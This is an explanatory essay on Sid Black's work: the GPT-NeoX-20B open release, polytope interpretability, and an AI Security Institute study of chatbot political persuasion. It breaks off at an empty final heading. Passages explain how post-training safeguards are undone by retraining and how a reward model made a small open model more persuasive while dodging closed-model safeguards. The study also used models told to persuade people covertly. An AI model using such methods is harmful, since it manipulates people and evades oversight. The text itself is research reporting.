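# Sid Black's work on open language models, interpretability and AI evaluation

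## EleutherAI and the release of GPT-NeoX-20B

Sid Black is a machine-learning researcher and engineer who has worked on open language models, interpretability and AI evaluation. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, with Connor Leahy and Leo Gao. He and Leahy then co-founded Conjecture, a British alignment company that launched in March 2022. They later stepped down from EleutherAI's leadership, as EleutherAI announced. Black then joined the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI systems, known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a research mentoring programme, his work at AISI is building evaluations of autonomy, which test what AI agents can do without human direction. AISI's staff page lists him as a research engineer.

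A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what it does. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, runs the network on billions of words and adjusts its weights to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or to refuse dangerous ones. The developer can then keep the weights and let customers send requests to its servers, or it can publish them. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. Anyone with the weights can examine the network's internals and train it further, including to remove its refusals. This matters for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, because the same access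 lets researchers study a model's faults and lets others exploit them.

### From a Discord server to GPT-Neo

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in mid-2020. The company kept the weights, sold access through its own servers and licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft, VentureBeat reported. Leahy, who had earlier tried to replicate GPT-2, suggested half-jokingly on a Discord server that someone should replicate GPT-3 too. He, Gao and Black set up their own server to do it, which they first called LibreAI. In a retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalled that nobody had expected to get very far. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) wrote in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, and that they wanted a model like GPT-3 that the public could use and scrutinise.

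Google lent the group specialised chips through a research programme, but the members calculated that a GPT-3-sized model would take more than two years to train on them. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner turned cloud provider, then offered graphics processors (GPUs) free of charge. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, make a smaller version of the model and publish the weights. The group had already intended to publish them, but because of this agreement its promise to do so dates from January 2021, a year before the model existed.

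Gao, Biderman, Black and colleagues (2021) assembled more than 800 gigabytes of training text for *The Pile* from 22 sources, including scientific papers, court opinions, books, program code and web pages. Black wrote the code for training and evaluating models on the collection. He also processed the YouTube subtitles and the pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and worked with others on the program code from GitHub. The Stack Exchange pages were formatted as questions followed by answers, and later research suggested that this format strongly affected how models trained on the Pile wrote code.

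The first models from this work were GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. Black is first author of the software release. EleutherAI considered the models proofs of concept and left them in storage for months. When Black announced the weights in March 2021, he said they had been "sitting around on our hard drives for ages". The public took more interest than the group had expected, downloading the models over 100,000 times within a few months. GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion weights by Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, followed in June.

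### Building the 20-billion-weight model

GPT-NeoX-20B is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a feed-forward part, which processes each list separately. The model has 44 layers and uses lists of 6,144 numbers (Black, Biderman and colleagues, *GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022). Each layer holds about 12 × 6,144² weights, or 453 million, so the 44 layers together hold about 19.9 billion.

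The team mostly followed GPT-3 but departed from it in a few places, including how the model represents word order. GPT-3 learns a separate marker for each position in the text. GPT-NeoX-20B uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in a token's list through an angle proportional to the token's position. Attention compares two tokens by multiplying their lists together. If the model has rotated one by *mθ* and the other by *nθ*, their positions affect the product only through the difference, *m − n*, so the model can use the distance between tokens without a marker for each position. The pairs rotate at different speeds, from fast to very slow, so the model can represent both short and long distances. The team rotated only the first quarter of the dimensions, which gave the best balance of performance and efficiency in its early experiments.

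Another change concerned speed. A transformer usually runs the attention part first and feeds the result to the feed-forward part. GPT-NeoX-20B runs both on the same input *x* and adds up the results:

*x* + Attention(LN₁(*x*)) + FeedForward(LN₂(*x*))

Here LN is a step that rescales the numbers. When several GPUs share a layer, they have to exchange results at each addition, and the parallel arrangement lets them do so once instead of twice. This had raised training speed by 15% in an earlier EleutherAI codebase. The formula has a second rescaling step by mistake. The team had meant to use one step for both parts, but noticed the error when training was too far along to restart. The paper reports the mistake, although small experiments afterwards showed no difference in performance.

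Black wrote the new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Its vocabulary is the same size as GPT-2's, at 50,257 tokens, but the team trained it on the Pile and gave it single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so indented program code takes fewer tokens. In a first draft of the paper, Black and colleagues showed a short function that takes 55 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and 39 with the new one.

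CoreWeave supplied twelve servers, each with eight Nvidia A100s, for a total of 96 GPUs with 40 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes each, the model's 20 billion weights would have filled one GPU's memory, leaving no room for the other quantities that training has to store. The team therefore split each layer across two GPUs and divided the stack of layers into four consecutive groups. One copy of the model occupied the eight GPUs of one server, with about 5 gigabytes of weights on each. Twelve copies trained in parallel on different text and combined the resulting updates to their weights.

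The twelve copies together process about 3.15 million tokens at each step, or about 472 billion over 150,000 steps. EleutherAI's second retrospective gives a rounder figure of 400 billion. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, was 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ according to the configuration table. The paper's main text gives a figure ten times smaller, apparently by mistake, since it also says that the rate falls to a tenth of its starting value, and the table lists a final rate of 9.7 × 10⁻⁶.

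The training run took 1,830 hours. It crashed more than once because the team had set aside too little storage for the intermediate copies of the model it wanted to keep, and forgot to clear space before the disk filled. The team had planned to stop after one pass through the Pile, but the model was still improving on both the training text and held-out text, so they continued into a second pass. Black announced the result on Discord at the start of February 2022, and EleutherAI put the weights online on 9 February under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

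### How the model scored

At its release GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest language model of its type with public weights. By the standards of 2026 it is a very weak model, and its scores are of historical interest. The nearest open rival was FairSeq 13B, from Meta. Across 32 evaluations GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22, worse on 4 and about the same on 6. GPT-3's largest version, DaVinci, with nearly nine times as many weights, stayed ahead on most tasks. These are scores without any worked examples in the prompt:

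| Test | What it asks | GPT-NeoX-20B | FairSeq 13B | GPT-3 DaVinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 0.720 | 0.709 | 0.752 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the sensible continuation | 0.535 | 0.554 | 0.592 |
| ARC (Challenge) | Answer school science questions | 0.380 | 0.345 | 0.435 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 0.259 | 0.270 | 0.409 |

GPT-NeoX-20B's worst result against FairSeq was on HellaSwag, and Black and colleagues could not explain why. The model did well on arithmetic for its size. It got 68% of two-digit subtractions right, compared with 58% for DaVinci, but only 10% of three-digit additions.

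The paper puts most emphasis on how the models' scores changed when the prompt included five worked examples. GPT-NeoX-20B's average score rose by 0.0598 and FairSeq 13B's by 0.0183. GPT-J-6B, also trained on the Pile, showed a similar gain to GPT-NeoX-20B, so the team suspected that the training data was responsible. Some of the gap may have arisen because the examples hurt FairSeq's performance, not because they especially helped GPT-NeoX-20B. With five examples, FairSeq's LAMBADA score fell from 0.709 to 0.518, while GPT-NeoX-20B's fell from 0.720 to 0.698.

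Scores like these also depend on how answers are graded. On one multiple-choice benchmark, EleutherAI found that grading a model on the text of the right answer instead of its letter raised accuracy about as much as increasing the model's size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion weights. The team made many design choices with code in mind but never tested GPT-NeoX-20B on coding, because it had underestimated the cost of the available benchmarks.

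### The argument for publishing the weights

Black and colleagues called the public release the most important contribution of their paper and argued against the prevailing view that large models were too dangerous to publish. It is hard to say how much of this argument is Black's own. The contributions appendix lists him as lead developer and overall point person, who worked on the training infrastructure, scaling experiments, position embeddings, tokenizer and evaluations. It credits the section on alignment implications to Gao, Leahy, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell. As first author, Black presumably agreed with that section, but its reasoning probably owes more to those four.

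Black does not seem to have argued the point anywhere else. The paper attributes EleutherAI's earlier defence of its plans, *Why Release a Large Language Model*, to Leahy, who also explained the policy to VentureBeat. Black's own public statements on the subject are announcements. In the Discord message about GPT-NeoX-20B, he thanked CoreWeave, gave the release date for the weights and linked to a longer notice, in which EleutherAI (2022) said it hoped access to models of this size would help research on the safe use of AI.

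Black and colleagues argued first that researchers need open access to large models, because some abilities appear only in large models and nobody can study a network's internal computations through a company's paid interface. They could point to studies that earlier releases had made possible, such as those of how models memorise their training data and where they store facts. This is the best-supported part of their case, but the support is weaker for the particular things EleutherAI gave away. The team had offered copies of the model from every stage of training to help researchers study how abilities develop, and about a year later it had received "zero serious requests" for them. Hardware was also a barrier. Running the model took two high-end consumer graphics cards or one professional card, and further training took much more. Black and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that wide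 access to models also requires wide access to computing.

They also denied that confining models to companies and governments would prevent harm. They observed that those who call for restriction intend to keep using the models themselves, and that organisations rich enough to train one are "overwhelmingly more likely to do large scale harm" than a random individual. That may well be true, but a public download reaches everyone, including criminal groups, not just one person, and release could still add danger of its own. The 2021 post has a better argument, which is that the most dangerous 1% of actors cause more than 99% of the damage, and well-funded actors can build such models whatever EleutherAI does. This is persuasive for propaganda, since a government can already hire people to write it. It is much less persuasive for attackers who lack skill rather than money, such as a novice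 who wants to make a biological weapon. In 2022 the distinction hardly mattered, because a model that failed nine times in ten at adding three-digit numbers was too weak to teach anyone virology.

The remaining premise is that the leading laboratories would gain little from the release. They already had stronger models, and the valuable discovery, that making models larger works, had been public since the GPT-3 paper. Later events support the premise fairly well. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had dropped to a three-way tie for sixth place among freely available models, the largest of which matched GPT-3 in size, so others would have filled the gap within months. But the premise covers only the leaders. Smaller developers got a trained model and working code for training more, and CoreWeave and a partner were offering the model through their own online service a week before the public could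 download it. Anyone who worries about the number of competitors as well as the speed of the front-runner has reason to count this against the release.

Black and colleagues wrote that their argument for open release "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", and they urged anyone else thinking of publishing a powerful model to consider what to release, how and when. The main circumstance was that GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe. *Why Release a Large Language Model* relies on the same fact. In it, EleutherAI said it would refuse to release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because no one could know what it might do. The argument therefore covers a model well behind others whose effects people have had time to observe, and how far behind it must be depends on what the leading models can do. Leahy and Black soon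 moved to a more guarded position on openness at Conjecture, which had a policy of withholding some of its research.

### Open weights in 2026

That circumstance has changed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) estimates that open-weight models usually lag closed ones by six to twelve months. In 2026 the gap is still months, and the best open models come from Chinese developers. Closed models are now far more capable than GPT-3. In 2025 Anthropic tightened security around Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers now worry about the random individual whom the 2022 paper could dismiss. With a lag of a year or less, open models should have reached a level comparable to Claude Opus 4 by about the middle of 2026.

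A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and withdraw the model, but no one can recall published weights. The safeguards added in post-training are also easy to remove, and most methods for making them more durable fail within a few hundred steps of further training. One explanation is that post-training changes the model only superficially and leaves the abilities built in pretraining intact, so a little more training undoes the change.

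EleutherAI, a non-profit institute since 2023, now includes durable safeguards for open-weight models among its main research areas, and runs an accelerator programme for safer pretraining with the research organisation FAR.AI. *Deep Ignorance*, a joint paper from EleutherAI and AISI, describes a method meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Black is not an author, but two of his colleagues on GPT-NeoX-20B, Stella Biderman and Quentin Anthony, are. O'Brien and colleagues flagged every training document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The stricter version of their filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining set. A milder version, used in the last phase of training, passed flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it cleared. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from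 scratch on the filtered and the unfiltered text.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on questions about hazardous biology. The team then attacked the filtered models by training them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, but their scores on those questions stayed low. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Ordinary further training on encyclopedia text quickly undid the post-training method but left the effect of filtering intact.

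This answers the misuse objection for one kind of misuse, though the models are small and the questions test factual knowledge as a proxy for dangerous ability. A filtered model can still use hazardous information if someone puts it in the prompt. A post-training safeguard helped against that, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot help with weights that are already public, including those of GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data included large collections of biomedical papers. Filtering is best suited to dangers that depend on specialised facts. It is hard to see which documents a developer would remove to stop a model from learning to persuade people, which Black and his colleagues at AISI later trained small open models to do.

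## Conjecture and the polytope lens

Black, Leahy and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London as a for-profit company that would do alignment research on a larger scale. In its April 2022 launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) said that its early staff had mostly come from EleutherAI or worked as independent researchers. Its investors included Nat Friedman, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, and Sam Bankman-Fried. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) dates the company's start to March 2022, while the anonymous *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) dates it to late 2021 and counts four employees at that point.

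EleutherAI had worked largely in public, but Conjecture adopted what it called "non-disclosure-by-default" and reviewed work internally before sharing it. It worried that alignment research would reveal ways to make AI more capable, and that publishing them would bring forward artificial general intelligence. Under Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, staff marked every project as secret, private or public. They could share secret projects only with selected individuals and private ones only with selected groups. The company also withheld its models by default, though it could release some after consulting outside researchers.

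The policy looks like a reversal for Black and Leahy, who had just released the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B, but Leahy denied that it was one. He wrote that Conjecture was "not a deep shift in my beliefs about open sourcing", because EleutherAI had never held that it should release everything and had itself delayed or withheld some discoveries. He did say that Conjecture was stricter and could keep secrets in ways that a volunteer community could not. His account fits the 2022 argument for releasing the weights, which relied on stronger models already existing. But Leahy was speaking for himself. Black presumably accepted the policy as a co-founder, but he does not seem to have said whether he had changed his mind about openness.

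### The problem with neurons and directions

At Conjecture, Black worked on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. This requires choosing which parts of the network to describe. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued that neurons, though the obvious choice, are often the wrong one, and proposed polytopes instead. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and produces one number, its activation. The paper has eleven authors, with Black and Lee Sharkey as equal first authors.

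Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and metal poles. Another, in OpenAI's language model GPT-2 Medium, responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

Researchers had tried to get round this by looking at directions. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, their activations are the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons. The hope is that each concept has its own direction, and that the distance along it shows how strongly the concept is present. But a network may need more concepts than it has neurons. It can then use directions that are not at right angles, which researchers call superposition, but activating one concept will slightly activate others.

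Nonlinear steps can suppress this interference. Suppose one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron with a high enough threshold will activate only when both are active, so it will pick out the car wheel.

The same nonlinear steps mean that the direction of a network's activations does not fully determine their meaning. Black and colleagues took the activations that a picture of a cougar produced in one layer of an image classifier and multiplied them all by the same factor. This left the direction unchanged, but with enough scaling the network classified the animal as a cheetah. The mistake was mild, so direction evidently carries much of the meaning, but the theory of directions does not specify the range of scales over which a direction keeps its meaning.

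### Polytopes and spline codes

The paper's proposal starts from what a nonlinear step does to its input. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Take a layer with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two neurons with outputs ReLU(*x*₁) and ReLU(*x*₂ − 1). One neuron is on when *x*₁ is above 0 and the other when *x*₂ is above 1, so the lines *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1 divide the possible inputs into four regions:

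| Region | Spline code | Output |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ > 0 and *x*₂ > 1 | 11 | (*x*₁, *x*₂ − 1) |
| *x*₁ > 0 and *x*₂ ≤ 1 | 10 | (*x*₁, 0) |
| *x*₁ ≤ 0 and *x*₂ > 1 | 01 | (0, *x*₂ − 1) |
| *x*₁ ≤ 0 and *x*₂ ≤ 1 | 00 | (0, 0) |

Each region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides that may extend to infinity. Within it, the layer applies one affine transformation, multiplying the input by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector. The spline code records which neurons are on (1) and off (0).

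The input (0.5, 0.5) gives the output (0.5, 0) and has the code 10. Four times that input, (2, 2), gives (2, 1) and has the code 11. Both inputs lie in the same direction from the origin, but their outputs do not, because the second neuron switches on once *x*₂ passes 1. Multiplying the original input by any positive number up to 2 would have kept the output in its original direction. Black and colleagues expected directions to be stable in this way when scaling stays inside a polytope. This is guaranteed only where the fixed vector is zero. For example, (4, 4) has the same code as (2, 2), but its output, (4, 3), points in a different direction from (2, 1).

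In a real network every neuron adds a boundary, and the boundaries from later layers bend where they cross those from earlier ones. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Thirty neurons allow more than a billion codes, though a network will not use all of them. One of the layers that Black and colleagues studied in InceptionV1 has an input space of 40,768 dimensions. They therefore worked with groups of similar codes. Similarity can be measured by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two codes differ, so 10 and 11 are at a distance of 1. The codes of neighbouring polytopes differ at a single neuron, and the polytopes usually apply similar transformations. They suggest that a network represents a single concept as a group of nearby polytopes.

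### Testing the idea

If that is right, small regions of activation space should each have a single meaning, even where a neuron has several. The team clustered activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2, and most of the clusters had one meaning. Some in InceptionV1 contained a particular kind of animal, and some in GPT-2 Small contained strings of DNA or expressions of a particular emotion. Clustering the spline codes by Hamming distance also worked, although a code records only which neurons are on, not how strongly. One cluster from an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one from a later layer contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

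This is weak evidence for polytopes in particular. Inputs with nearly the same activations tend to be similar, whatever the right unit of description is. Black and colleagues noted that any method that groups activations that are close enough together should find such clusters.

The team also tested whether directions change their meaning as they cross polytope boundaries, which a strong version of the polytope view implies. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates data as sums of a limited number of non-negative components, to find 64 directions in the activations of one layer of GPT-2 Small. These directions were largely monosemantic, with one meaning each, and so were directions that the team found in InceptionV1. Some directions therefore keep their meaning across most of the polytopes in a layer, as the simpler theory of directions predicts.

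Black and colleagues also predicted that a trained network would place more boundaries between pictures of different things than between pictures of the same thing. They measured the density of boundaries by dividing the Hamming distance between two pictures' codes by the straight-line distance between their activations. In the two-neuron example, one boundary separates (0.5, 0.5) from (2, 2) over a distance of about 2.1, a density of about 0.47. In InceptionV1, the density was slightly higher between image classes than within them. This difference was very unlikely to be chance (*t* = −14.7, *p* = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶), but a large sample can produce a large *t* even when the difference is small, as Black and colleagues describe this one. The pattern did not appear in an untrained network, and it grew stronger in layers nearer the output, where activations are more closely related to the image's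 class. Both facts suggest that training puts the extra boundaries between classes.

The remaining prediction, about the cougar problem, was that dense boundaries should mark the range of scales over which a direction is valid, because crossing many boundaries would change an activation's meaning. The team scaled activations up and down and measured the boundary density. It peaked about halfway between the original activation and zero. A shell of dense boundaries surrounded the origin in every direction they tried, including random ones, though again not in untrained networks. Further out, the activations crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the network's classification kept changing. Boundary density therefore marked only the inner limit of a direction's valid range. It did not predict failures like the cheetah, which occur when activations are scaled up and which had helped to motivate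 the idea.

### Whether polytopes were useful

Polytopes describe a ReLU network exactly, but they replace global directions with ones that apply only locally. Black and colleagues wrote that they were "not sure" the gains outweighed this drawback. They did not yet have a way to break a network down into features that could be understood separately. They also had not worked out how to handle transformers, in which attention multiplies activations from different tokens together, or smooth nonlinearities such as GPT-2's, which blur the boundaries between polytopes.

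Conjecture was harsher in its November 2022 retrospective. It called the practical utility of polytopes "negligible", because the research had not given anyone something new to do with a network, and said that the team had spent too long polishing the paper. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a post by two anonymous writers, described the polytope work as exploratory, with limited evidence and unclear hypotheses, and said that the evidence Conjecture did present looked cherry-picked. Conjecture called the post a "hit piece" but agreed that its own research output had been weak. The complaint about limited evidence is fair, but the charge of cherry-picking fits poorly, because the paper reports the matrix factorisation result and the partial failure of one of its own predictions.

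A later blog post, *On polytopes*, raises the more technical objection that the shape of any one polytope is mostly noise, and that only averages over many polytopes are worth studying. Its analogy is a drawing program that can produce only straight lines and approximates a sine curve by joining randomly chosen points on it. The lengths of individual lines reveal almost nothing about the curve, but their density is informative because a good approximation needs more lines where the curve bends sharply. The InceptionV1 results are consistent with this objection, since both measurements that separated trained from untrained networks were measurements of density.

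### Reading the weights directly

Black and Beren Millidge, another author of the polytope paper, also tried a method that sets nonlinear steps aside. They studied a model's weights instead of its activations, using the singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix *M* as

*M* = *USV*ᵀ

The columns of *U* and *V* are perpendicular directions called singular vectors. The diagonal matrix *S* holds the singular values, which measure how much *M* stretches its input along each direction, so *M* has the most effect along the directions with the largest values. Millidge and Black took singular vectors from weight matrices in GPT-2 models and converted each into token scores, using the matrix that the model uses to turn its final internal state into a prediction.

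The highest-scoring tokens were often related in meaning. In one attention head of GPT-2 Medium, the top tokens for one vector were about writing, while those for others were about recordings, newspapers or social media. Millidge and Black judged 70–80% of the top 50 vectors in the later layers to be highly interpretable. When they deleted a vector from the weights, the model's scores changed more for related words than for unrelated ones.

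A reader asked how this fitted with the polytope paper, which had argued that scale matters as well as direction. The reply conceded that it did not fit, and said the team was trying many perspectives without being committed to any of them. Another reply was presumably written by Black, since it gave most of the credit for the work to Millidge. It described linear features as "almost certainly low hanging fruit" and warned that understanding all of them would probably not fully explain a network's behaviour. This is one of the few technical opinions that seem to be Black's alone, and it agrees with the polytope paper's argument.

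A matrix has no more singular vectors than dimensions, so the method cannot find every concept's direction if a network represents more concepts than dimensions. Other researchers have still pursued the approach. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) cites Millidge and Black's finding and derives features from the weights of a different kind of layer. *Beyond Components* uses singular directions to separate several computations inside one attention head, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* presents the decomposition as an alternative to training a second network to interpret the first.

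### Sparse autoencoders and the return to neurons

The usual second network is a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, typically with more entries than the layer has neurons, and rewrites each list of activations *x* as

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

with nearly all of the strengths *f* equal to zero. The polytope paper had come close to this. Black and colleagues observed that sorting activations into clusters is like using a dictionary in which only one entry can be active at a time, and that it would be better to allow several. Sharkey went on to lead Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders, then left, along with many of its other interpretability researchers, after the company changed its research agenda. Black's interpretability software at AISI in 2026 also supports methods that work mainly with directions.

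In 2023 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Its researchers started from the same premise as Black and colleagues, that single neurons are active in many unrelated contexts. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this premise was mostly wrong. Cammarata had helped produce some of the original evidence for it.

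Much of Cammarata's case rests on InceptionV1, the network in which Black and colleagues found their neuron for dog noses and metal poles, although they used a version with an added normalisation step. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. A well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars turned out to detect a V shape common to the two, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of MIT Technology Review's reporting. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. He cautions that the figures depend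 on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by studying what neurons contribute to a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John the Evangelist. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

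Some researchers remain unpersuaded. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a technical companion to the essay, has firmer evidence, at least for one model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a Qwen model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

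inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it needed rose about twentyfold. So even if each neuron is readable, explaining a single prediction of a large model may involve a great many of them.

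The new findings weaken the motivation for the polytope paper. Black and colleagues looked for a new unit of description partly because neurons seemed to mix unrelated meanings. If most neurons have one main function, there is less need for a replacement. This also weakens one of their reasons for expecting polytope boundaries to follow meaning, which assumed that networks use these boundaries to keep overlapping concepts from interfering with each other.

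Black and colleagues' argument about scale still holds, because it follows from the arithmetic of ReLU and would be true even if every neuron had a single meaning. It also gets some support from work on neurons by Tigges and colleagues, who found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range, and that descriptions of what a neuron does are most accurate there. A description that ignores activation strength would miss this, and Black and colleagues had made a similar point about directions.

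## Experiments on political persuasion at the AI Security Institute

At AISI, the British government's AI testing body, Black moved from studying what happens inside models to measuring what they can do. According to MATS, he builds autonomy evaluations and is interested in how AI agents could cause harm. He also worked on a large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. Black is one of the paper's ten authors, and the list of contributions credits him, Kobi Hackenburg and Luke Hewitt with training the models. It does not credit him with experimental design, analysis or writing, so the paper's conclusions about politics probably owe more to his co-authors.

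### Measuring a change of opinion

The team ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with British adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but this counts some of the 42,357 individuals more than once. Each participant received one of 707 political positions at random, for example that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated three statements about the position from 0 to 100, and the team averaged the ratings to measure their opinion.

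Most of them then had a text conversation with one of 19 language models. The model had instructions to persuade them of the position, or to strengthen their support if they already agreed, without revealing that aim. Participants had to complete two exchanges and could continue for up to ten. On average, they completed seven in nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the statements again.

A control group had no persuasive conversation, and most of its members instead chatted with a model about something non-political, such as dogs or working from home. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final opinions, adjusted for their opinions at the start. If the control group finished at 60 and the other group at 69, the effect would be 9 percentage points. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, the difference should come from the persuasion rather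 than from, for example, answering the same questions twice.

### Size, personal data and facts

Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each tenfold increase in pretraining computation adds 1.59 points. Post-training could make a bigger difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from August 2024, although the team believed the two were equal in scale. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, scale had no reliable effect.

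Personalising the messages helped even less, adding 0.43 points on average and no more than one point with any method. The team gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in later experiments also details such as age, education and party. These results suggest that tailoring messages to the individual, often the focus of fears about political chatbots, is a minor part of the problem.

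The instructions given to the model mattered more. The team wrote eight prompts. The simplest, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, produced an effect of 8.34 points. A prompt to supply facts and evidence produced the largest effect, 10.60 points. Two techniques from political campaigning did worse than the simplest prompt: appealing to the listener's moral values, and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing.

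Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to the number of checkable claims a model made. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. But they randomised the prompts rather than the claims, and a model prompted to be informative may also write longer messages and sound more authoritative. The experiment cannot fully separate those effects from the effect of the claims.

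### How a small open model caught up

The result most relevant to open weights concerns Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights that is small enough to run on a laptop. The team first trained it to hold ordinary conversations, using a dataset from which they had removed refusals. They then tried two ways of making it more persuasive.

One approach was to train the model further on about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first experiment, so that it would imitate them. This made no significant difference. One possible reason is that a conversation can look successful because the participant was easy to persuade.

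The other was a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The team made it by training GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from a conversation up to a given point, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In the new experiment, Llama wrote 12 candidate replies to each message from the participant. The reward model scored each candidate in the context of the conversation so far, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score. Llama's weights stayed the same throughout.

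These are the effects from the second experiment, in percentage points:

| Model | Without reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.93 | 8.97 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.55 | 8.40 |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.44 | 11.50 |

The reward model made the small Llama 51% more persuasive. This put it ahead of a Llama fifty times its size that had no reward model, and level with GPT-4o. The closed models gained almost nothing in this experiment, and only 0.8 points on average in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the closed models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

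Hackenburg slightly overstated the result when he said, in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), that very small models can be fine-tuned to match massive proprietary ones. Fine-tuning Llama to persuade did not help, and the match was with one version of GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5 remained about 2.5 points ahead.

Even so, the finding matters for open weights, because a company cannot withdraw a model that a propagandist has already downloaded. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on closed models. This fits the 2022 claim by Black and his EleutherAI colleagues that restricting large models to companies and governments would not prevent harm, but it fits only because capable small models are already public.

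The method also needs more than model weights. The team used a closed model to do the choosing and trained it through OpenAI's paid service, which OpenAI could deny to a propagandist. An open model could probably do the same job, though the team did not test one. The training data is harder to obtain. It consists of tens of thousands of conversations, each with a measurement of how far it changed someone's mind. The team published its code and summary data but withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. Restricting the data may now do more to prevent this kind of misuse than restricting the weights.

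### The cost in accuracy

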